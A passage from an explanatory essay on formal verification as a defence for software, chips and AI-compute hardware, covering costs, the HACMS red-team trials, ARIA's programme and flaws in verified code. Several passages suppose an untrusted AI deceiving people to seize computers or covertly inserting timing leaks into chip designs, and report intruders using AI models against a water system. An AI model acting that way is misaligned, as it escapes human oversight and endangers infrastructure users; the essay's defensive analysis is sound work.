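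Plans for controlling untrustworthy AI often assume that the people checking the AI have less computing power than it does. If they had to write the proofs themselves, a burden of 10 would make such plans unworkable. Under the proof-only restriction, the untrusted AI has to supply the certificate and people only run the checker, which Dougherty expects to be possible on an ordinary laptop in most cases. Banks' software suppliers already follow a similar principle by paying for their own security audits.

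Patching software is less ambitious than proving it correct, but the cost is still very uncertain. The blogger niplav estimated what it would cost to have AI find and fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software, without proving that none remained. The median was about $1.9 billion, but the 5th percentile was $31 million and the 95th was $168 billion, more than 5,000 times as much. Niplav thinks these figures are too low because they leave out project set-up, human supervisors, testing equipment and the search for flaws that arise only when several programs interact. The range is too wide to tell whether a charity could pay for the work or only a large government could. The estimate also used much older AI prices, and the price per token has since mattered less than the number of tokens needed to find a hard flaw.

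### Old programs whose purpose nobody wrote down

Specifications are hardest to write for old software. COBOL, which dates from 1959, still runs much of banking and government. A proof needs an exact mathematical account of what a program means, but each company that sold a COBOL compiler added its own extensions, so a program's meaning depends on which compiler it was written for. Researchers who attempted such an account in the 1990s said it covered only 40 per cent of the language. The people who understood a particular program have also often left.

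*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to pay a few start-ups to generate verified replacements for popular open-source software. Decades of decisions about what the software should do survive only in email chains, bug reports and tweets, which an AI agent may never see. The agent could produce a flawless proof about a replacement that is missing a feature a hospital needs. Organisations that run the old software may not know everything the software does either.

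The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied that this problem won't matter much in the long run. He gives the example of control software for one process in a nuclear power plant, which engineers designed decades ago using experience that has since been lost. Reconstructing its requirements would be perilous. Chlipala would instead have AI redesign the whole plant from a simpler specification, that it should produce electricity safely. This might avoid the reconstruction, but defining "safely" brings back the problem of modelling the physical world, and a utility can't replace its plant as easily as a program.

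Another commenter's answer is more useful in the short term. Nobody can write a full specification of Linux, but it's easy to specify a sandbox whose programs can't write to files outside it. Engineers could prove that Linux enforces this one property without verifying everything else it does. This works for security because people can often state what software must never do without describing everything it should do. The engineers would still need an accurate model of the machine.

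Sometimes the old program itself can help test a specification. OpenNET describes how AI generated an interpreter for part of Python, together with a proof that it conforms to a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. COBOL systems could be tested the same way, although random tests may never reach a rule that applies only to pensions from 1974, and the method also copies the old program's mistakes.

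Specifications taken from existing tests are cheap but narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) examined the OSS-Fuzz proofs and found that each covers only one way of using a library and can hold even when the library contains bugs. For example, a proof based on a test that opens a file, reads it once and closes it might not cover an application that reads the file twice. The researchers have published broader specifications for 29 libraries as open challenges. The cost of proving those would better indicate the cost of a secure library than the cost of the original 239 proofs does.

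*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also reports that specifications and models are now the bottleneck at a verification company. It adds that formal models can be worth building even before anyone completes a proof, because engineers can use them to test new versions of a program. In one case, a few short prompts to Claude produced formal descriptions of a code library and 16 proposed fixes. This is a good return on very little money, but it doesn't show whether the library is now correct.

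### Upkeep, consent and adoption

A proof applies to one version of a program, and popular programs change every week. Each new feature needs its own proof and may break old ones. If engineers have to redo a fifth of the proof each year, in five years they spend as much on upkeep as they spent on the original proof. AI can repair many broken proofs without help, which may reduce the upkeep expense to a modest computing bill. But a new feature may also require a change to the specification, and a person has to approve each change.

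The maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, also have to accept the changes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VEX in NixOS* (DaTosh, 2026) reports that most projects have slowed feature development to deal with this year's flood of AI-assisted vulnerability reports. The administrators who install the updates are struggling too. The OSS-Fuzz work alone uncovered hundreds of bugs, some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes, and someone has to review every fix. A certificate could reduce this work, since reviewers would need to read only the specification. Maintainers who distrust AI-written code might accept it more readily if they had helped write the specification.

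Verified replacements have not been widely adopted. Project Everest, which began at Microsoft Research in 2016, aimed to build verified software that could directly replace the programs behind secure web connections. Ahman et al. review its successes and failures almost ten years later. One of its products was miTLS, a verified version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Most organisations still use OpenSSL, which nobody has fully verified. Few use miTLS, partly because developers would have to rewrite applications to call its different set of functions.

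Smaller pieces of verified software have done better. Firefox adopted code from HACL\*, Everest's cryptographic library, although the machine-generated code didn't match the browser's style, which slowed the process. CompCert has users in a few safety-critical industries, but most programmers avoid it, partly because its output can run more slowly than that of compilers with unverified optimisations.

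AI should help with several of these obstacles. It can match an old library's functions, follow a project's style and prove that faster code is still correct. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that verification sometimes improved speed, because it let them try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. AI can also prove theorems about the programs people already run, as the OSS-Fuzz and Signal projects did. Nobody then has to switch programs, though users still have to install fixes for any bugs the proofs uncover.

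That last step can take years in the most critical systems. However cheap proofs become, makers of medical devices will still need a regulator's approval for some updates, and operators of a water plant may still prefer a known flaw to an hour of downtime.

### Who would pay

A verified library benefits everyone who uses it, whether or not they helped pay for the proof. Suppose a proof costs $1 million and saves each of 1,000 firms $10,000. The total benefit is $10 million, but no firm saves enough to justify buying the proof alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. Cheaper AI reduces this problem, because if the proof cost only $10,000, any one firm could buy it and break even.

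Past spending on such public goods has been small. Niplav notes that Google's $600,000 for testing open-source software was considered remarkable, and that a European Union programme spent about €340 million on open-source projects between 2018 and 2025. The median estimate for patching is several times that amount. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) want governments to treat mathematical verification as a national mission. The OpenAI Foundation has promised up to billions of dollars to make society more resilient, which would include verification.

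Skilled people may be scarcer than money. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends spending largely on people, through short courses for programmers, an international fellowship, and engineers whom a city or company could borrow to secure a particular system. It argues that training has to happen worldwide because banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico need this help as much as American ones. It also recommends rewards for anyone who finds bugs in proof checkers. Chlipala thinks single American university groups already train more capable people than all the AI safety fellowships together. Experts take years to train and AI prices fall much faster, so people will probably account for a growing share of the cost.

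### Rewriting code in a safer language

About 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities come from failures of *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C and C++ leave this to the programmer. Rust's compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules that prevent such errors, except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe". Researchers have proved that the rules work, though not that the compiler applies them correctly.

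The US defence research agency DARPA funds automatic translation through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. The Great Refactor, a policy proposal, would use AI to translate widely used open-source libraries. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* acknowledges in a footnote that rewriting is probably cheaper than full verification, though it covers fewer kinds of flaw.

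Rust's advantage is greatest in upkeep. Each time someone changes the program, the compiler rechecks its rules in minutes and at almost no cost. It checks each function largely on its own, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code. Claude's proofs about compiled C libraries need repair whenever the libraries change. But the C libraries are already in use, and Rust developers would have to persuade the same maintainers and users who ignored miTLS to switch.

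Rust doesn't prevent the other 30 per cent of vulnerabilities, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. Only a proof against a suitable specification can rule those out, and most programs have no such specification. For a large codebase without one, translation into Rust looks like a better use of money than proof. Proofs make more sense for the small parts where a single logical mistake would expose everything else, and for confirming that a translation behaves like the original.

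### Which systems to verify first

The essay's own recommendation is to start with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines. It names five. At a tenfold speed-up, the two scaling rules give these costs in person-years:

| Program | What it does | Lines | Square law | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Separates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 | 10 |
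| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 61 | 11 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 444 | 30 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines in Linux | 150,000 | 450 | 30 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones, browsers and applications | 156,000 | 487 | 31 |

Verifying all five would take about 1,500 person-years under the square law and 110 under the proportional rule. A government or a large company could supply either amount of labor. Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code suggests that the table may overstate the work for programs that already have specifications.

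What a program does matters as well as its size. For resilience against a hostile AI, programs that isolate other programs from each other deserve priority. Firecracker and KVM keep one customer's programs away from another's, so a proof that either does this correctly would protect people from software that nobody has verified. Isolation is also fairly easy to state as a property. A proof that SQLite never loses data would be valuable to its users, but it wouldn't contain an attacker who got in through another program.

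The computers that run AI are another candidate for verification. RAND, an American research institute, has studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure them, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) has opened the question to public discussion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for protecting users' data and a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). The data centre would be divided into strictly separate zones. Some links between zones would be data diodes, hardware that lets information travel in only one direction, and engineers would formally verify the protocols that govern what crosses between them.

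RAND says operators could build such a centre now with proven technology, but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because outside connections would be limited and the software would rarely change. Those restrictions make it unattractive for a commercial chatbot, but they remove most of the work that would remain even if proofs were easy to produce. There is little code, and it needs few new proofs because it rarely changes. A single owner pays for the work, decides what the specification requires and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to install the result.

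## Whether verified software favours defenders over attackers

A design like RAND's is worth building only if proofs stop attackers who would have beaten ordinary security. A May 2026 call for proposals offers £20 million from ARIA for AI-assisted verification in cybersecurity. In it, Ammann argues more broadly that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software, and that proofs could give defenders a lasting advantage.

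### Fixing flaws and ruling them out

Attackers need one chain of flaws that leads to something valuable, while defenders have to secure every way in. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann writes that AI that finds flaws helps both sides about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old machines or machines that can't stop running. A backlog of known fixes is already waiting to be installed. Each fix removes one flaw, and nobody knows how many remain.

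A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Once engineers have proved that a program never writes outside its own memory, even a much better bug-finding AI can't find an input that makes it do so, unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Ammann limits her claim to *pure cyber* attacks, which consist only of "sending bits through wires". This excludes deceiving staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with products before delivery, and physical side channels. Within those limits, every attack works by making code do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, there is no unintended behaviour for attackers to exploit.

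Suppose a company's systems have 100 components, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and use. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such flaw is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

If each of a system's 100 components independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 per cent. Halving the flaw rate of every component lowers this to 39 per cent. Proving 90 components flawless and leaving the other ten alone lowers it to about 10 per cent. Testing would have to cut the flaw rate of all 100 components tenfold to do as well.

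Real components are neither independent nor equally reliable. Engineers will probably verify the easy ones first, and the ten they leave unverified may be the least reliable. If those ten each have a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and the other 90 each have a 0.5 per cent chance, the company's initial risk is almost the same, at 62 per cent, but verifying the 90 reduces it only to 40 per cent.

Components also share code. If all 100 use one library and only the library can be flawed, the company's risk is only 1 per cent, but a flaw would affect every component at the same time, and every other company that uses the library. Verifying the library would barely change an average company's risk in a given year, but it would remove a way to attack thousands of companies on the same day. Resilience is meant to prevent such widespread losses.

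Finally, an attacker who gets into one component may need to get through another to reach anything important. If every route to a water plant's pumps runs through one gateway, a correct gateway protects the pumps even if the other 99 components have many vulnerabilities. Where verified components sit can therefore matter more than how many there are. The call prioritises such choke points, and the best evidence for Ammann's view comes from an experiment that relied on one.

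### The helicopter experiment

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Its managers describe the results in Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), *The HACMS program*. The vehicles included cars, a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

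DARPA hired professional hackers as a *red team* to attack the vehicles and report what worked. Before the researchers changed anything, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could take over the quadcopter in flight, and according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, it could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

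The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of code. They proved that it never misuses memory, that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team had another six weeks, with the same access to the code and documents, and couldn't break in.

This result alone is weak evidence of how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also gave it a new processor and operating system and a safer programming language. Requiring credentials might have stopped much of the original attack without any proof.

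A second test distinguished these causes better. The researchers used seL4, the verified kernel, to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held ordinary Linux with unverified camera software. They then gave the red team complete control of the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. In six weeks, the red team destroyed the camera software but could neither leave its partition nor disturb the flight. The main barrier between the red team and the controls was the separation that seL4's proofs guarantee.

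Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter in the same way, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In February 2017, it flew with a pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus loaded during maintenance attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter completed its route safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference could break the quadcopter's camera software but could not get from there to the controls.

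Most of the software on these vehicles remained unverified, and no theorem covered a whole vehicle. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks and radio jamming from its scope. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing leaks. The method is also better suited to systems whose parts can be isolated. A helicopter can fly without its camera, so engineers can isolate the camera almost completely. But a hospital's records system has to exchange data with most of the hospital's other software, so much of that software would have to be trustworthy too.

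The red team also consisted of people working for six weeks, years before AI could find flaws on its own. Its failure is good evidence that the vehicles had become much harder to attack, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a far more capable attacker. DARPA says the tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them.

### Repeating the experiment with AI

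ARIA's call would repeat much of this with AI doing most of the proving. ARIA offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each of three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify software, and £2 million to £3 million to one independent Red Team. In each eight-week cycle, a Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for one, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the Red Team's report and choosing a harder target. ARIA expects a Blue Team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle.

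Suggested targets include gateways that protect critical infrastructure, the software administrators use to log in to servers, the systems that run AI models, and proof checkers. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish every specification and proof. Ammann also wants them to have a realistic plan for getting somebody to use the result, which HACMS mostly left until its last phase.

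The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams throughout the six weeks of building, so it begins its attack with full knowledge of the system. But it then has one week to attack up to five systems, compared with six weeks per round in HACMS. AI may make up for the shorter time, but one week without a successful attack would still prove little. The trend over the cycles planned until November 2027 will be more useful evidence, particularly whether the Red Team keeps succeeding as the targets become more ambitious.

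ARIA planned to notify the winners by 31 July and start work on 1 September, with the first attack due in mid-October. In mid-November, Ammann's programme page still listed the announcement of the teams as due "in the coming months", and ARIA was accepting more Blue Team applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a cut-off of 31 October for the next batch of applications. So ARIA has not published the teams' names or any results, and the case that verified software can withstand a serious attack still rests largely on HACMS.

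### Flaws in verified systems

Verified software contains flaws, most of them just outside what was proved. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in the verified compiler CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. The researchers tested the verified core for six years of processor time and found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler.

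The cryptographic library HACL\* shows the same pattern over a longer period. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on its nine years of use in products such as Firefox and Linux. The library consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified code, little more than 1 per cent of the total, that connect it to different kinds of computer. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified code.

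During a dispute about libcrux, a newer library that his company Cryspen develops, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three. One was in the specification of a rounding step. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program should add N/2 before dividing, but the specification added 1,664 whatever the value of N. When N is 16, an input of zero should give zero, but the specification requires 104, so a program that satisfied it would be wrong.

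The full study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Those four are the biggest problem for Ammann's argument, which assumes that the specification describes what people want. Since Kobeissi went looking for flaws in verified libraries, we can't tell from the count whether such libraries have more or fewer flaws than ordinary ones. He also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon handled them better, by documenting what the proofs cover and rerunning the proofs whenever the code changes. Some of the false confidence that Kobeissi objects to can therefore be corrected with little work.

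Human experts developed these libraries. Among programs that AI has verified, lean-zip is one of the few that anyone has publicly attacked at length, and both flaws Claude found in that attack were outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* adds that Claude, which didn't know the code was verified, called it "genuinely one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

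A flaw in a proof checker could be worse, because it casts doubt on every certificate the checker has accepted. After the Lean kernel failed in July 2026, Brossard (*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026) warned security engineers that a malicious software package could carry a false proof of any safety property. He rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and noted that Lean had no private channel for reporting such flaws. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting these bugs.

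Recovering from a faulty checker is unusually simple, though. Users install the corrected version and recheck their old proofs, as Brossard recommends, and only the proofs that now fail need attention. AI also helps find the bugs. Trail of Bits discovered a disagreement between Lean's definition of a text-handling function and the compiled version while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part within about three hours and the rest within five days.

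Attackers can also exploit layers below the one a proof covers. Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, but a compiler can undo this when it optimises the code. Bhargavan says Cryspen offers no proof that the compiled version of libcrux resists timing leaks. Ammann proposes extending proofs from source code to compiled code and eventually to the processor, since each further layer removes more of what attackers could use. The 2026 proofs about compiled code are already the first of these steps. Extending proofs to the processor is harder, partly because makers describe many processors only in manuals that run to hundreds of pages and are sometimes ambiguous.

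These cases support a weaker version of Ammann's claim. Proofs greatly reduce the amount of code in which attackers can expect to find a flaw. Defenders and attackers can both concentrate on what is left, so a proof gives the most protection when the unverified part is very small or, like the helicopter's camera, unable to do much harm.

### How much damage proofs could prevent

According to the call, cyber attacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year, and pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of that. Ammann concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year.

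The total comes from a 2019 European Commission document, which the call cites for a cost of £5 trillion in 2020, twice the 2015 figure. The call extends the trend to £10 trillion in 2025, which it describes as a "naive projection". Cybercrime would then cost more than a tenth of world economic output, which is hard to believe. Ammann's trillion doesn't require a total that high, since 30 per cent of £5 trillion is £1.5 trillion. But the £5 trillion is an old estimate of something that victims often conceal.

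The call cites two 2025 reports for this share, one from Google Cloud and one from Verizon, which analyse how attackers got in. Such reports count break-ins, but the call applies the percentage to financial losses. The share of break-ins and the share of losses can differ a lot. Suppose 35 of every 100 break-ins exploit flaws in code. If those cost half as much as the others on average, they account for 21 per cent of the losses, and if they cost twice as much, they account for 52 per cent.

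The value of a solution also depends on how attackers respond. A criminal gang that can no longer get in through software may telephone an employee instead. If the total is £2 trillion, the share is 35 per cent, proofs cover half of the relevant flaws, and attackers find another way in half of the time, the saving is £175 billion a year. Every number here is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the saving could easily be far below a trillion. Verification would still be justified, because £175 billion a year is more than ten times the one-off $16 billion that verifying Linux would cost under the more favourable scaling rule.

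Ammann acknowledges that the excluded attacks are serious and need other defences, but argues that if proofs secured the code, defenders could spend their limited time on everything else. HACMS suggests that proofs can also help with some of the excluded attacks. In its final tests, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that came with malicious software could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. The proofs limited what the malicious software could do once it was inside, although they didn't keep it out. The pure cyber share therefore leaves out some of the benefit of proofs.

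Annual losses are a poor guide to decisive value because most of them come from crime, and criminals mainly want money. An AI trying to take over computers on a large scale would care more about which systems it could reach, and if it was good at deceiving people, it could use the methods that pure cyber excludes. Isolation would still limit what any one deceived employee could give away, but it wouldn't help if the AI deceived the people who set the permissions for each part of the system.

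### While old software is still in use

AI was finding flaws in old software well before it could verify much of that software. The call reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview then found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

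In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This bears on Ammann's premise that such AI helps both sides equally. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, though exploiting a flaw helps them decide which fixes are urgent. Attackers need to exploit flaws, so a model that improves mostly at exploitation helps them more.

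The head start was short. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network by December.

Using Mythos, to which it had early access, and other models, Mozilla found and fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* treats this as a reason for alarm, since attackers will have the same tools. It mentions that intruders used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system that serves Monterrey, a Mexican metropolitan area of more than five million people. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest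 in concluding that patching can't work. The 423 fixes could equally mean that AI will soon have found nearly every serious flaw in Firefox. If a stronger model searches the same code next year and finds very little, patching will have worked for that code, though new features will bring new flaws.

Until then, how long each flaw stays open matters more than the number of flaws. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of ten serious flaws a year in a system, at random times, and the operator takes 14 days to install each fix. At least one flaw is then open about 32 per cent of the time. If AI raises the number to 100 a year and the operator still takes 14 days, at least one is open about 98 per cent of the time. To return to 32 per cent, the operator would have to install each fix in about a day and a half.

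Verification tools can increase the number of vulnerabilities discovered, because trying to prove a program safe often reveals cases in which it isn't, as happened with xv6 and the OSS-Fuzz libraries. Anyone can run these tools on open-source code and keep the results secret. Attackers can also learn from published proofs which parts of a system to ignore and which assumptions the proofs depend on.

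The tools are still more useful to defenders. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and ordinary bug-finding AI can find one with less effort. Only a defender needs to know that no flaws of a certain kind remain, which a finished proof establishes. The HACMS red team had all the source code and design documents and still failed to compromise the system, so publishing them does not necessarily make a well-designed system vulnerable. The risk is greatest for programs whose owners have no plan to verify them, since attackers can use the tools against these programs but no proofs protect them.

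In the meantime, whether an organisation benefits therefore depends largely on how fast it can change its software. A browser developer with many engineers and automatic updates may benefit. A water company with 20-year-old controllers that it can update only during a planned shutdown is likely to be worse off. Verified replacements wouldn't help such a company soon, since ARIA's teams have until late 2027 just to build their components.

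For this reason, Ammann favours components that fit in front of old equipment, such as a verified gateway that decides who can connect to it. The HACMS researchers called their version of this a "seismic retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. They first ran the helicopter's existing mission software unchanged on seL4, then split it into isolated parts and rewrote only the most important ones. Boeing engineers who were not specialists in formal methods did most of that work. A water company could install a gateway without touching its controllers, but someone would still have to work out and list the connections the plant needs. A mistake in that list would leave a way in for attackers, and no proof about the gateway would reveal it.

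## Certificates for hardware designs and control systems

A verified gateway runs on a processor, and every proof about its software assumes that the processor follows its *instruction set*, the published list of operations a program can use and the result of each. If the processor sometimes lets a program read memory it shouldn't, an attacker can get past a gateway whose code has no flaws. The pumps behind the gateway follow the laws of physics, and nobody can describe a working pump as completely as an instruction set describes a processor. Engineers can produce certificates for both processors and machinery such as pumps, but those for machinery depend much more on measurement.

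### What a proof about a processor establishes

Engineers describe a processor in a language that specifies how its registers, small stores of bits, change at each tick of a clock. Software tools then turn this description into a layout for the factory. The usual theorem is that the description implements the processor's instruction set, whatever program the processor runs.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the processor and the official description of its instruction set start in the same state, they produce exactly the same sequence of reads and writes to memory. Microsoft designed this small open-source processor for embedded devices. Each memory address a program uses on it comes with limits on what the program may do there, which the program can tighten but should never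 be able to loosen. The work revealed about 30 bugs, four of which let programs loosen these limits. A proof about software would have missed those four because it would have assumed that programs could not do this.

The official description can also be wrong. While verifying the xv6 operating system, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal model of RISC-V. Such an error matters less if engineers prove that the chip follows the model and that the software works on any machine that follows it. The software will then work on the chip, even where the model differs from the published manual. But verified software usually runs on chips that nobody has compared with the model.

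### Why chipmakers already pay for proofs

Most software companies have found it cheaper to tolerate bugs than to prove their code correct, partly because they can send users a fix. A chip company may have to manufacture the chip again to fix a bug. In 1994, Intel offered to replace Pentium processors that divided certain numbers incorrectly, at a cost of $475 million. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design, reports that verification, which includes testing as well as proof, takes more than 60 per cent of the design cycle.

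Chip companies also tend to have specifications already. Before engineers design an arithmetic circuit, they often write a C program that computes the right answers, and commercial tools can prove that the circuit gives the same answers. In *FormalRTL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write circuits from such programs, the largest more than 1,000 lines long. Whenever a circuit was wrong, the checking tool produced an input that exposed the mistake, and the agents used that input to repair the circuit.

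For more complicated designs, the tools often don't produce a full proof. They may prove only that nothing goes wrong in the first 50 ticks after the chip starts, which leaves open a failure at tick 51. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each tick and returns to 0 after 14. To prove that it never shows 7, engineers might assume that it doesn't show 7 now and try to prove that it won't at the next tick. This fails because a counter showing 5 would go to 7. The real counter never shows 5, but the assumption doesn't exclude it. The proof works once they add a helper property, that the counter always shows an even number. For a real chip, experienced engineers can spend months looking for the right helpers.

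### What AI has added

Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for this search in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. They collected 587 difficult properties, 343 of them from commercial processor designs. GPT-6.1-sol, running in software built for the task, proved an average of 80.5 per cent across 13 families of designs, compared with 36.4 per cent when the same model ran as an ordinary coding agent. With the purpose-built software, it proved all 104 properties of one 68,400-line commercial design. One part of another processor needed almost a thousand helper assertions.

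For the commercial designs on which the agents proved every property, a standard tool could check the finished proofs in 21 minutes or less. Without the helpers, the tool found no proof in 12 hours. Quick checks are useful because engineers repeat them after every design change. However, human experts wrote the properties for the commercial designs and reviewed those for the open-source ones. Ding and colleagues don't claim that proving the properties is enough to approve a chip for manufacture.

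AI has also helped to verify a kind of processor that is harder to verify. Fast processors often start an instruction early while an older one waits for data, which can produce odd results when several cores share memory. Suppose one core writes 1 to location x and then to location y, both of which held 0. Another core reads y and then x. If the second core reads x early, it can find 1 in y but 0 in x. RISC-V allows this when x and y are different locations but forbids it when they are the same. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives the first proof that a buildable processor of this kind produces only permitted results, for any program and any number of cores. AI agents wrote most of the proof, but Lee and Kang designed the processor, its specifications and the invariants. The proof doesn't cover caches, and the design lacks some standard features,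 such as starting several instructions at once.

Most complete results still concern small processors. The AI system in *CIll* (2026) found helpers for three small RISC-V cores, and *LACE* (2026) warns that similar checks may be impractical for high-performance processors. Hickey's small chip was only partly built from verified pieces. In the version he first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the rest directly in an ordinary circuit language. The proof Irving predicts for a whole commercial chip would require experts to verify the parts and then prove that they work together.

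### What a proof about a chip leaves out

The theorem is about the chip's circuit description, and the factory might make something different. An ordinary defect can break a wire, and sabotage can be worse. *Provably safe systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, describes an attack that hides a capacitor on the chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and a backdoor opens once the charge is high enough. A proof about the circuit description does not protect against this attack, because the description does not include the capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro call for secure factories, a record of where each chip has been, and designs that sensors can inspect for changes.

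A specification can also leave out timing. An instruction set defines the result of a multiplication but usually not how many clock cycles it takes. A circuit that finishes early when one of the numbers is 0 meets the specification, but anyone who can time it can learn whether a secret number is 0. An engineer might add this shortcut to save power without noticing the leak, and an untrusted AI could add it deliberately. People who accept the AI's designs therefore also need a proof that the time taken doesn't depend on secrets.

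### Hardware for enforcing agreements about AI

All these gaps matter more when a chip's owner has a reason to tamper with it, as two states would if they promised to limit AI training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor* that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through. ARIA commissioned the report, which Ammann and Dalrymple co-wrote with others.

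The guarantee processor can record how much computing a training run uses. It can combine its record with those of other chips and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the processor's secret signing key and may also destroy the chip.

States could use this only to check one another's promises, or they could have the chips enforce those promises. A chip might block the training of any model above the limit, and several states might have to approve any change to the rules. The chip could also stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months. *Provably safe systems* describes a more direct control, an AI chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to run. A regulator could slow or stop the chip by withholding them.

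AI could help to verify the guarantee processor and its programs, which resemble the small processors and software that AI has already verified. No theorem can establish that the enclosure will resist a well-equipped state laboratory, so people would have to test it by attacking samples. Petrie and colleagues also want experts to take finished components apart and compare them with the published design. They expect the security and the methods for checking claims to take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes the option of changing the firmware and software of existing chips, which would avoid waiting for new chips.

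Even perfect hardware could detect only differences in the computation, and the same search for flaws in a program can serve someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing chips without the enclosure.

Petrie and colleagues calculate when such an agreement would last. It would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if states saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and if they didn't value winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce roughly. If the balance of power is worth 1, and catastrophe and defeat are worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth

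0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

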